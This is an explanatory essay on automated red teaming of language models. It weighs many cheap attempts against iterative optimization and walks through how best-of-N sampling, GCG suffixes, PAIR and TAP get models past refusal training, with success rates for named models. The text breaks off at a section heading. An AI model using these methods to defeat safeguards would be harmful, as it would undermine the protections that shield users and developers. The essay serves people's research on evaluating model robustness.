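# Breadth of search versus depth of optimization in automated red teaming

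## Automated red teaming and the ways to spend its budget

Red teaming an AI model means attacking it to find out how it fails. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including unforeseen behavior. Human testers can write the attacks themselves. In automated red teaming, a program writes them, often a second language model, and it can produce hundreds of thousands.

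Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) described an early version of the procedure in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They noted that the expense of manual testing limited the number and variety of test cases people wrote. In their experiment, one language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier marked the offensive answers. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies (3.7%). That count doesn't show how many different faults the chatbot had. Nor does it show whether the testers would have learned more by using the same computing power on fewer, better questions, a choice that anyone testing a model on a fixed budget faces.

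### One run, step by step

Suppose the operator of a shop's support assistant, a language model, has given it a staff discount code and told it never to reveal the code to customers. The goal of the test run is to find out whether a customer can get the code out of it. The assistant is the target, the model or agent under test. The attacker is the program or model that produces test inputs meant to make the target fail. In this example, it is another language model that knows the goal.

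The attacker writes a customer message, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a failure. The judge can be a classifier, a language model or an ordinary program. For this goal, a short program that searches the reply for the discount code is enough. (Perez and colleagues propose, among other judges, a short function that looks for social security numbers.) If the reply contains the discount code, the tester records the message, the reply and the verdict. If it doesn't, the attacker tries again, with or without looking at what went wrong. An attempt is one input sent and one reply judged. The budget is the limit the tester sets, measured in attempts, tokens, arithmetic operations, money or time, and the choice of unit can change which method looks more efficient.

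A string search works well here because there is a fact to check, but it misses replies that reveal the code without printing it exactly. A language model judge would catch more of those, but unless testers give it the real code, it will also count replies in which the assistant made one up. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the true criterion for a failure, which testers can seldom consult directly, from the judge that stands in for it.

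The gap between the two matters most when real failures are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a run that reported many successful attacks, most of which turned out on inspection to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. According to the paper, typical pattern-matching judges detect about 90% of real failures but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. Suppose 1 attempt in 100 truly succeeds. Out of 10,000 attempts, such a judge flags 90 of the 100 real failures and 2,970 of the 9,900 harmless replies, so about 3% of its alarms are real. This problem is worst for strategies that rely on huge numbers of weak attempts.

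### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and access

The attack on the discount code is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not. The injection is direct if the customer types the text, and indirect if the assistant reads it in material it is working with, such as a web page or an email. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it is trained to refuse. The attack on the discount code is not a jailbreak, because models are not trained to treat discount codes as dangerous and only the operator's instruction protects this one.

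*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a similar case to distinguish jailbreaks from direct prompt injections. Revealing a company's pricing algorithm may be fine during an internal audit, while helping with a bioweapon is unacceptable in every context. An agent that withstands every jailbreak may therefore still fall to a direct prompt injection. The survey *SoK* (2026) defines a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its mechanism, so an attack can be one, the other or both. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead classify attacks by who acts against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, and in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user. The discount code fits this scheme awkwardly because the customer is the attacker and the shop is the victim.

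Counts of successful injections tend to be more reliable than counts of successful jailbreaks because the two are judged differently. In agent benchmarks, as *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes them, a program usually decides whether an injection worked by checking what the agent did, for instance whether it sent the forbidden message. Jailbreak studies more often need a model to read a reply and grade its harm.

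Attackers also differ in what they can see of the target. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the target's parameters and internal states and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. At the second level, the attacker sees the target's replies and the scores it assigned to possible next tokens. At the third, the attacker sees only the text of the replies. The second and third levels are both called black-box access, which is usually all that testers of hosted commercial models have.

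The work needed to refine an attack depends on the attacker's access to the target. An attacker with gradients can identify promising changes before the target replies, but the search can still be long. Nasr and colleagues cite a well-known gradient method that takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each, to optimize a string of 20 tokens. An attacker without gradients has to learn from replies, and when the target is an agent, each reply requires a full run of that agent. Damianakis and Psounis work under this restriction, with an attacker that sees the visible transcript of each attempt and whether it succeeded, but no weights, scores or system prompt. An attack is adaptive if it changes in response to how the target or its defense behaves, whatever the level of access.

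### What a success rate counts

Papers usually summarize a run with an attack success rate (ASR). ASR@k is the share of test goals for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the denominator is goals, because the name suggests a share of attacks. If a tester sets 100 goals and reports an ASR@50 of 80%, then at least one of the 50 attempts succeeded for 80 of the goals. The figure does not measure how many of the 5,000 attempts succeeded.

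The value of k matters a great deal. If every attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 0.01, a single attempt almost always fails, but 392 attempts succeed at least once with probability 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first method picked one of 392 replies for each goal and counted the goal as broken if that reply succeeded, while the rival had only one reply per goal. The difference in k alone can produce a gap that large.

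### Breadth and depth as settings of one loop

Breadth means spending the budget on many attempts that do not build on one another. Depth means spending it on successive improvements to one attack. Both are settings of a single loop, adapted here from Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. A run has T steps. At step t the attacker may improve its input, using anything that earlier steps produced, and then draws n_t replies from the target for the judge to score. The number n_t can be zero. If the improvement at step t costs c_t and each reply costs r, the tester has to choose T and the draws so that the total stays within the budget B:

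Σ (c_t + n_t · r) ≤ B, summed over t = 1, …, T.

In a pure depth search, the draws are (0, 0, …, 0, 1). The attacker improves one input repeatedly, and the target answers only the final version. In a pure breadth search, the draws are (1, 1, …, 1), and each step produces a new, unrelated input instead of improving the last one. Best-of-N sampling is a pure breadth search with N independent attempts, of which the tester keeps the most successful.

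Drawing one reply per input does not by itself make a search broad. An attacker that reads each refusal and rewrites its message also draws one reply per step, but it searches in depth because each attempt builds on the last. Drawing many replies from one unchanged input gives only limited breadth. The attempts are independent, but they can expose only the failures that this input can trigger.

With 100 attempts at the support assistant, a broad search sends 100 unrelated messages without using the replies. A deep search sends one message and rewrites it 99 times. A mixture of the two could send ten opening messages and rewrite each nine times. Damianakis and Psounis built a program that runs such mixtures. In its fullest setting, it tries one stock attack, then 132 inputs that each follow a different entry in a catalogue of ways to construct an injection, then up to three rewrites of each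 of those inputs that failed, for at most 529 attempts per goal. Another setting skips the catalogue and makes up to 601 attempts with the stock attack and rewrites of it.

Quality-diversity search combines breadth and depth more closely. It is a form of evolutionary search that keeps the best solution found in each of many categories, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists Rainbow Teaming as the example from red teaming. The archive stores one or more attacks per category. For the support assistant, the categories might be combinations of message topic and length. At each step the program takes an attack from the archive, alters it, sends the result to the target, and stores the new version if it beats the attack currently stored in its category. Individual lines of attack get deeper over time, and the categories keep the search from putting all its effort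 into one line. The improvement step can start from any attack in the archive, whereas a plain deep search starts from the latest one.

A trained attacker falls outside the scale from breadth to depth, because training improves the attacker's own weights. Most of the computation happens before the run begins, and each new attack then takes little. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest case so far, an OpenAI model that learned to attack a varied population of defender models while the defenders learned to resist it. The training used computing power comparable to that of some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. GPT-Red can also query its target and revise an attack before submitting it, which adds depth during the run.

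A trained attacker's N independent attempts all draw on the same learned behavior, so they may be less broad than they look. If training has rewarded a few attacks that work, the attacker may keep repeating them, which is called mode collapse. Perez and colleagues anticipated this in 2022 and penalized their attacker for drifting too far from its initial model.

### Three aims that call for different searches

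Some testers want to show that a system can violate one given requirement. Engineers who test aircraft systems and self-driving cars call this falsification, which Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define as finding a disturbance that makes the system violate a stated safety property. One counterexample is enough, so it makes sense to concentrate the search on the most promising attempt. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), however, falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave others unexplored.

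Estimating how often a target fails means averaging the probability of failure over the conditions the system will meet. The attacker's best input is little help here because real customers may never write anything similar. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) therefore recommends realistic phrasing when the aim is to estimate violation rates in live traffic. Plain sampling is impractical for rare failures, since an event with probability one in ten million turns up about once in ten million tries. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address this problem for a fixed input. They alter the model's weights so that the failure becomes common, sample from the altered model, and weight each sample by the ratio of its original probability to its altered one. In their most verifiable tests, on small models and events rarer than one in ten million, this was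 on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for the same computing power. The method estimates how often one input causes a failure, but does not identify which other inputs are a concern.

The remaining aim is to list the different ways a target fails, and the choice between breadth and depth is hardest to settle for this aim. A distinct failure mode is a class of failures that counts once, no matter how many inputs trigger it. Coverage is the share of a stated set of failure classes or attack techniques with at least one success. Suppose 41 of 100 attempts make the support assistant leak its code, 40 through one weakness and one through another. The tester has found two failure modes, and a developer who repairs only the first still has an assistant that leaks. People disagree about how finely to divide failures into classes, and the number of failure modes found depends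 on that choice.

Most papers report success on given goals. Damianakis and Psounis observe that most adaptive attackers aim to maximize ASR, which measures how often a target breaks, not how many ways it breaks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that when evaluations neglect novelty and the range of categories, it is hard to tell whether a target has become more secure overall or has only adapted to a known set of tests. A search with a higher ASR can also find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, a red-teaming system that ran one search devoted to exploiting what already worked and another devoted to exploring. The exploiting search had the higher ASR, 45.5% to 40.0%, but found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while the exploring search found 81.

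## The case for many cheap attempts

A language model normally picks each word of its reply at random, according to probabilities it computes. The same message can therefore get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next, so one refusal is weak evidence of how often the target would refuse. Drawing another reply takes little compute, and a thousand draws can run at once because none needs the result of another, whereas a deep search has to finish each step before starting the next. If a target fails once in a thousand replies, three thousand replies will show the failure about 95% of the time, even if the tester doesn't know where to look or why the target fails.

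### Half a million questions

Perez and colleagues relied on this reasoning in 2022, arguing that most test questions could be useless as long as a few among thousands or millions worked. Their first attacker was a general-purpose language model that had not been trained to attack. They gave it the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, had it continue the list repeatedly, and kept half a million different questions. Writing a heading for a new kind of test usually took them a few minutes.

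The researchers also reused the chatbot's replies to look for text copied from its training data, which they defined as 13 consecutive words that also occur in a training document. They found 1,709 replies containing copied text, and in 821 of them the copied passage occurred only once in the training corpus. Questions refined to provoke insults would probably have turned up little leaked data.

The researchers then tried to raise the success rate in three ways. In the few-shot version, they put five earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, favoring those that had drawn offensive replies. In the supervised version, they trained the attacker on the questions that had worked. In the reinforcement-learning version, they rewarded it for offensive replies and tried three penalty strengths for drifting from the initial model. The table shows how success and variety changed. Self-BLEU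 measures how much the questions overlap in wording, so a higher score means less variety.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker, no examples | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
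| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human attackers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

With the weak penalty, the attacker succeeded eleven times as often as the untrained one, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had learned to keep asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, because the answers were often offensive. This is an early case of the mode collapse that later work on trained attackers tries to prevent. For a tester who wants a list of different faults, thousands of questions about invisibility may amount to one finding. The table can't show which attacker exposed the most faults, because overlap in wording is only a rough proxy for overlap in causes, and the researchers grouped only the untrained attacker's successes.

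The few-shot result favors breadth more, since success doubled and variety hardly fell. The attacker didn't need to be large, either. An untrained model with 7 billion parameters, one-fortieth the size of the first, drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time and asked more varied questions. When its examples came almost entirely from earlier successes, the rate rose to 13.4%, slightly above the human attackers' rate, and the questions stayed just as varied. Part of this gain came from provocation, as the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from about 5% to 36%.

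### Random changes to one request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a single harmful request. Its program makes random surface changes to the request while keeping it readable, sends the result to the target and has a judge check the reply. It repeats this with new random changes until an attempt succeeds or it reaches a limit, which was 10,000 attempts for text. The researchers tested 159 requests and read every reply that the judge had flagged.

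A single unchanged request almost never worked on the commercial models of the time. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 0.6%. Trying changed versions of each request raised it to 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% after 100 attempts, in a run that cost $9, and 89% after 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more resistant and ended at 50%. Researchers disagree about exactly how the success rate grows with more attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, while *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each attempt as a draw with an unknown chance of success. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that no fixed power law holds.

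To test whether the successes came from changing the request or simply from asking many times, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times unchanged. On three leading models, 500 changed versions succeeded on between 24% and 68% of the requests, 3.5 to 22 times as many as the unchanged repeats. They also ran the attack with the target's own randomness set to its minimum, which lowered the success rate by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Variety in the inputs therefore accounted for much of the success, even though each change was trivial.

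Successful inputs were often unreliable. When the researchers sent successful text inputs again, 100 times each, the inputs produced harmful replies only 30% of the time on average, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers looked for features that set successful changes apart and found none. They concluded that the method exploits randomness in the system rather than discovering inputs that dependably cause harm. This doesn't matter to an attacker who needs only one harmful reply, but it makes such an input less useful to a developer who wants to know what to repair, since the input may fail on the next try and has no visible feature to learn from.

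A tester using this method also has to decide how many replies to draw from each variation before moving on to a new one. Biroli modeled this choice and ran tests on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the target's numerical representation of the input. The analysis assumes that each variation has its own chance of success. At first, another reply to the same variation is as useful as a reply to a new one. Later it is less useful, because a variation that has failed many times is probably a bad one. For the four safety-trained models, Biroli estimated that this change happens somewhere between 2 and 15 replies. If trying a new variation takes no more work than drawing another reply from the old one, as in best-of-N jailbreaking, the tester should draw only one reply from each.

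### What an improvement step costs

The advice changes when each new input takes a lot of compute to produce, as it does in attacks that optimize their inputs. Beyer and colleagues measured how much compute this takes in five published attacks, which ranged from gradient-guided searches to one in which an attacker model rewrites its message after reading the target's reply. They ran the attacks on four open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, two of them with additional defenses, using the first 100 requests of a standard benchmark as goals. They saved the prompt from every step of every attack, drew many replies to each one and scored them all, which took more than five billion generated tokens. From these scores, they could work out what any division of compute between improving prompts and sampling replies would have achieved.

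One improvement step took between 35 and 392 times as much computation as generating one reply of 256 tokens. PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites its messages, had the lowest ratio. A gradient-guided search that also generates and scores replies had the highest. GCG, the best-known gradient-guided attack, had a ratio of 92, so a run of 250 steps uses as much computation as 23,000 replies. The standard version of GCG then samples one reply from the finished prompt. Stopping one step earlier would free enough computation for 92 more.

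At equal compute, drawing more replies per prompt raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. The versions with more sampling needed up to 100 times less compute to match the success of the original attacks. Matching that success took the least compute with 100 to 200 replies per prompt, and the best number was higher when the goal was more harmful replies. For GCG against Llama 3.1 8B, the best results consistently came at or near 500 replies, the most the researchers tried.

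More replies also changed which model looked safer. Under GCG with one reply per goal, Gemma 3 1B failed on 25% of goals and Llama 3.1 8B on 32%. With 50 replies, Gemma failed on 73% and Llama on 65%. Gemma produced more of the rare but severe outliers that a test with a single reply mostly misses.

So many improvement steps achieved so little because they mostly made the target less likely to refuse and did little to make its compliant answers more harmful. The judge's scores fell into clusters that corresponded roughly to refusals, compliant replies with nothing useful in them, and harmful replies. As GCG ran, refusals became less common, but the harmful share of the remaining replies hardly changed on three of the four models. The researchers had suspected that this was because GCG's objective rewards agreeable openings, but a variant that rewards harmful content directly showed much the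 same pattern, which they could not explain.

The support assistant from the previous section shows why this favors sampling. Suppose it refuses 99% of the time and reveals the real code in half of its other replies, so one attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. An optimizer that reduces refusals to 90% raises that chance to 5%. Sampling ten replies to the original message gives a 4.9% chance of at least one success and, by Beyer and colleagues' figures, takes less compute than a single improvement step of any of the five attacks.

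Most of the attacks did not consistently improve the prompt. Beyer and colleagues drew 50 replies from the prompt at each step and compared the results with those of the first prompt. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR reliably improved it as the run went on. One of the other attacks started from handwritten templates that already worked well on two of the models, which left it little room to improve. PAIR also draws a reply at every step, so its successes partly reflect the number of draws.

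Unequal numbers of tries can create a gap between two methods, as the previous section showed, and *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns of the same problem in attacks that unfold over a conversation. For single-message attacks, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method that rewrites its request, with up to 25 replies per goal, beat a fixed template with one reply by 32 percentage points. When both could use at most five replies, the rewriting method trailed by 50 points. The second test also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

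Optimization still helped in Beyer and colleagues' tests. Against Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 50 replies per unaltered request succeeded on 46% of the goals, and sampling 1,000 succeeded on 65%. A version of GCG that aimed to make the start of the target's reply less predictable reached 84% with 50 replies. The gap was wider on a version of Llama 2 7B with stronger refusal training, where 1,000 replies per unaltered request succeeded on about 9% of the goals and 50 replies per ordinary GCG prompt succeeded on 37%. The study strongly supports sampling more than one reply, but it gives much less support to a search that never improves its inputs, at least on a target that refuses almost everything. It also measured compute in arithmetic operations on small open models. The researchers ran two of the attacks on a model with 70 billion parameters and found the same benefit from sampling, but did not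 test hosted commercial models.

Some of the gains from sampling could come from judge errors, which affect searches that make many weak attempts the most. To check this, Beyer and colleagues had two people grade 400 replies that the judge had marked as harmful. They agreed with the judge on 59% of the flagged replies from the original single-reply attacks, and on 54% in the riskiest cases, where the judge had flagged only one reply out of many. Correcting for these errors lowered GCG's success rate with 50 replies on Gemma only from 73% to 70%, because most successful runs contained several flagged replies. This small drop is reassuring as long as the errors are independent, since several flagged replies are no better evidence than one if the judge misreads the same kind of reply every time.

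Other results suggest that judges can fail in this way. Nguyen and colleagues took 50 requests that had all failed in their main experiment and sent each one, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B 100 times. Half of the requests succeeded according to a language model judge that scored how specific and convincing the replies were. All 50 succeeded according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, though some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Biroli found a similar gap between two trained judges, which flagged 4.4% and 0.3% of the same set of replies. A blind human audit confirmed only 14% of the first judge's flags, against 79% of the second's. Repeated sampling still uncovers real failures according to the stricter judges, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of judge.

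### Many cheap queries or fewer good ones

A tester can also spend a budget on a cheaper attacker instead of on more replies. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested this choice as part of a study of failures too rare for ordinary tests. An evaluation usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while a widely used model handles billions a day. They call the probability that a given query produces an unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. If each of n queries gets one reply and their probabilities p₁ to pₙ can differ, the earlier formula for at least one success becomes

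1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 queries each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. No single query would have looked dangerous in a test, which is the main reason to care about failures that appear only after many draws.

To predict such failures from a small test, Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability p of each query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For high scores, they find that

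log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

which is a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate how bad the worst query would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, their estimate was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of the forecasts about misuse. The method gets its information from queries that failed to produce the behavior but came closer than the rest. It needs an independent sample of queries from the same source as the later ones, and a broad search supplies one. A deep search can't, because it changes the queries as it goes.

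The allocation test compared queries written by two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable and more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The goal was to find the query most likely to produce a specified harmful statement. The budget covered between 10,000 and 90,000 queries from Haiku, or between a tenth and a hundredth as many from Sonnet. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries from each model to forecast which one would find the more dangerous query for the same money.

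Across 223 combinations of budget, price and sample size, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. The forecast was right 79% of the time when the two results differed by a factor of more than 100. The 54% may be the more useful number, because it means neither model was a safe default. In one example, Sonnet's queries were more dangerous and improved faster as their number grew, but Haiku still produced a more dangerous query when it generated ten times as many. The cheaper model can win by producing more queries, but a tester has to sample both models to find out whether it will.

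Jones and colleagues also warn that an optimizer can find failures too unusual for any user to encounter, and can miss common ones if it searches the wrong kinds of input or gets stuck. Their own method assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, and an adversary who adapts to the target will break that assumption. The score in the allocation test also depended only on the single most dangerous query, so the test doesn't show whether cheap queries would have exposed more kinds of failure.

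### Many successes with one cause

Best-of-N jailbreaking succeeded on 78% of 159 requests, or about 124, by applying random surface changes to each one. These successes may amount to a single failure mode, because a developer who made the target insensitive to such changes might prevent most of them at once.

Repeated draws from one prompt are narrower still, and success rates can hide this. Beyer and colleagues found little difference in results between drawing all replies from the final prompt and spreading them over the prompts from every step. This shows that a tester who watches only the success rate may see no reason to look for variety. It doesn't show that variety is useless, because the prompts in such a run are successive versions of one attack.

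Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each took to succeed, and the rankings for different models were usually similar, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. A red team with a small budget will therefore tend to succeed on the same easy requests whichever model it tests, and spend its remaining attempts on requests that the model may never comply with.

The best reply to this objection comes from the search with the most varied questions. Perez and colleagues sorted the 18,444 failures found by their untrained attacker into 100 groups by wording. They chose the number of groups in advance, so it doesn't measure how many distinct faults there were, but the groups did point to different problems. In some, the chatbot went along with a question's dubious premise, such as being free to act without consequences. In others, it gave a vulgar answer to an innocent question about an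 embarrassing moment. The researchers traced one offensive joke to the training data, where it occurred 546 times. They also listed the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, and 37 of them never appeared in the data from paid human attackers.

The search still covered only the topics the attacker tended to generate. Common topics in the half million questions were work, school, family, romance and hobbies, roughly what one would expect from a list of questions to ask someone. Perez and colleagues warn that an attacker's biases make some topics rare in its output and that generating many questions only partly compensates. A fault in how the chatbot handles tax advice could easily have gone unnoticed. To test whether the chatbot gave out phone numbers, they changed the heading and generated 100,000 questions on that subject, which drew 3,206 replies containing a number.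 Some of these were real helpline numbers that the chatbot gave in the wrong context. The independent attempts were as easy to generate as before, but a person had to think of the category.

On recent models, the quality of the variation matters at least as much as the number of attempts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Applying six fixed transformations to each request produced 46,956 attempts per model on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, of which 0.17% and 0.04% succeeded. Six attempts per request are far fewer than 10,000, so this doesn't show that best-of-N jailbreaking would fail today, but it suggests that mechanical changes have become much less effective. An attacker model that reworded each request persuasively,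 without seeing any reply, did better. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded on 7.6% of the requests, close to the 8.8% for a search that used the target's replies to refine its attempts. Against Opus 4.8, the rewording succeeded on 3.0% and the search on 8.5%. Against Fable 5, the figures were 0.4% and 5.0%.

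## The case for optimizing each attack

In Franco's tests, reading the target's replies helped most against Fable 5, the model that blind rewording hardly ever broke. Three models are too few to establish that feedback helps more against harder targets, but there is reason to expect it. If an unguided attempt succeeds once in a million tries, a tester needs millions of attempts to be fairly sure of seeing one success. Few testers can run that many when the target is an agent and every attempt is a full run.

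Feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose a message gets the discount code out of the support assistant only if it has six properties, and a random message has each property with probability 1/10, independently of the others. Without feedback, the attacker needs a million attempts on average. If the attacker can tell from the replies which properties a message already has, they can keep those and look for the next one, which takes about ten tries per property, or sixty in all. With m properties of probability q, feedback reduces the expected number of attempts from (1/q)^m to m/q.

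The saving disappears if the attacker can't see partial progress. If an assistant sends the same refusal to a message with five of the properties as to a message with none, the attacker can't tell which is closer to working. Nasr and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no score turns a guided search into a random one, so they had a separate model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defense against prompt injection, reports the same problem with a published optimizer run on its defended models. For most combinations of model and defense, the optimizer's reward stayed at zero, so it could not tell a better attack from a worse one. The paper does not count these runs as evidence of robustness.

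A search that looks hopeless can still improve quickly. In one of Nasr and colleagues' runs, scores stayed uniformly low until the attacker found a few messages that partly worked, and then they rose fast. The low early scores also complicate the case for depth, because the targets that most need a guided search may be the ones whose refusals reveal the least about how to improve an attack.

### Changing one token at a time

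Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) gets its feedback from inside the target, so it needs white-box access. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The program adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and adjusts the suffix to lower a loss:

L(x) = −log p(y | x).

Here x is the whole input, y is a fixed opening that agrees to the request, and p is the probability that the target begins its reply with y. The loss can fall while the target is still refusing, because y can become more likely without becoming the most likely opening. A judge that reads only the refusals would not detect this change.

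At each step, the gradient gives a rough estimate of which substitutions would lower the loss. GCG draws a random sample from the most promising ones, computes the exact loss for each and keeps the best. An older method, AutoPrompt, is almost identical but picks one position in the string in advance and tests substitutions only there. Zou and colleagues tested how often each method could make a model produce an exact harmful sentence, giving both the same number of candidates per step. GCG succeeded on 88% of the sentences with Vicuna 7B and 57% with Llama 2 7B, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%. Both methods follow the gradient, so the large difference comes from comparing a wider range of changes at each step.

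Optimization can also produce a reusable attack. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 requests at once, and it worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2 7B. By contrast, inputs found by best-of-N jailbreaking often fail when sent again, even for the same request.

These results date from 2023. Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* that OpenAI's GPT models now refuse most of the attacks reported for GCG. The original figures also depend heavily on how success is measured. Zou and colleagues optimized a separate suffix for each harmful request to Llama 2 7B and reported 56% success. A later test of GCG on the same model, using different requests and a judge chosen for its low false-positive rate, found 2%.

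### Revising after each reply

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) presents PAIR, a method for attackers who can see only the target's replies. An attacker model receives the goal and writes a message to the target. If a judge decides that the reply doesn't meet the goal, the attacker model reads the reply and the verdict, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. The attacker model has the whole exchange in its context, while the target receives each message without the earlier ones.

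PAIR runs N of these conversations in parallel, each for at most K rounds, so it makes at most N × K attempts. Chao and colleagues call N the breadth and K the depth. With 90 attempts, a tester could run 90 conversations of one round, a single conversation of 90 rounds, or anything in between.

"Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" tested conversations of up to 12 rounds against Vicuna 13B to decide how many conversations its method, PAIR, should run and how long each should be. Attacks were most likely to succeed in the first or second round, and each further round helped less. In conversations longer than 50 rounds, results got worse because the attacker got stuck in a loop. The paper therefore used 30 conversations of three rounds each, so a third of PAIR's full budget goes to first attempts, even though the method is known for refining its attacks.

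This is good evidence against very long conversations, at least with the attackers of 2023, but weaker evidence about hard targets. PAIR broke Vicuna, an easy target, on 88 of 100 requests. A conversation also stops when it succeeds, so later rounds cover only the requests that have already proved difficult. The case for depth concerns models like Llama 2 7B, Claude 1 and Claude 2, on which PAIR's success rates were 4%, 3% and 0%. Three rounds of feedback were clearly not enough against these models, and a test on Vicuna can't show whether thirty would have been.

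The attacker's starting knowledge also mattered. Removing the example attacks from its instructions cut success on Vicuna from 93% to 76%, while removing the written assessment cut it only to 87%. The examples supply knowledge from earlier attacks, which a broad search could use just as well.

### Branching and pruning

PAIR runs its conversations independently, so if one comes close to succeeding and 29 make no progress, all 30 still get the same number of rounds. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) presented in *Tree of Attacks*, concentrates on the promising attempts. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search, which extends several candidates at once and keeps only the best few after each round.

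In each round, the attacker writes b different revisions of every message it has kept. To save queries, a second model discards revisions that have drifted from the original request. The target answers the rest, a judge scores the replies, and the program keeps the w messages with the highest scores. It stops at the first success or after d rounds. Mehrotra and colleagues used b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. Setting b to 1 and turning off both pruning steps (the off-topic filter and the score cutoff) gives a single PAIR conversation, so b and w control breadth and d controls depth.

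The researchers tested what each part of the method contributes, using 50 harmful requests to GPT-4 Turbo. The full method succeeded on 84%, with an average of 22.5 queries. A run without branching uses far fewer queries, so they repeated it 40 times per request and counted a success if any repeat worked. Success was still only 48%, with an average of 33.1 queries. Without the check for drift, success was 72% and the average number of queries more than doubled to 55.4, partly because irrelevant messages could take the place of relevant ones among the ten kept each round.

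The most useful result here is that the 40 independent deep searches used more queries than the tree and still did much worse, so neither more starting points nor more revisions can explain TAP's advantage. It seems to come from comparing branches and dropping the weak ones. The sample is small, though (84% and 48% are 42 and 24 requests), and covers one target.

Against other models, TAP usually beat PAIR with fewer queries. On GPT-4, TAP had a 90% success rate with about 29 queries per request, while PAIR had a 60% success rate with 38. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP also succeeded more often than PAIR, 60% compared with 24%, but it needed 116 queries per request to PAIR's 55. TAP almost always failed on Llama 2 7B, where its success rate was 4%.

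Gradients and revision can also work well together. Ahmed and colleagues computed a new GCG suffix in every round of PAIR and attached it to the attacker's message. Like TAP's designers, they had noticed that PAIR's revisions often wander from the original goal, and they hoped the suffix would prevent this. On Llama 3, the success rate rose from 58.4% for PAIR alone to 91.6%. Running a GCG optimization in each round takes far more computation than PAIR, however, and whether the gain is worth the extra computation remains an open question.

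### Twelve defenses that had looked strong

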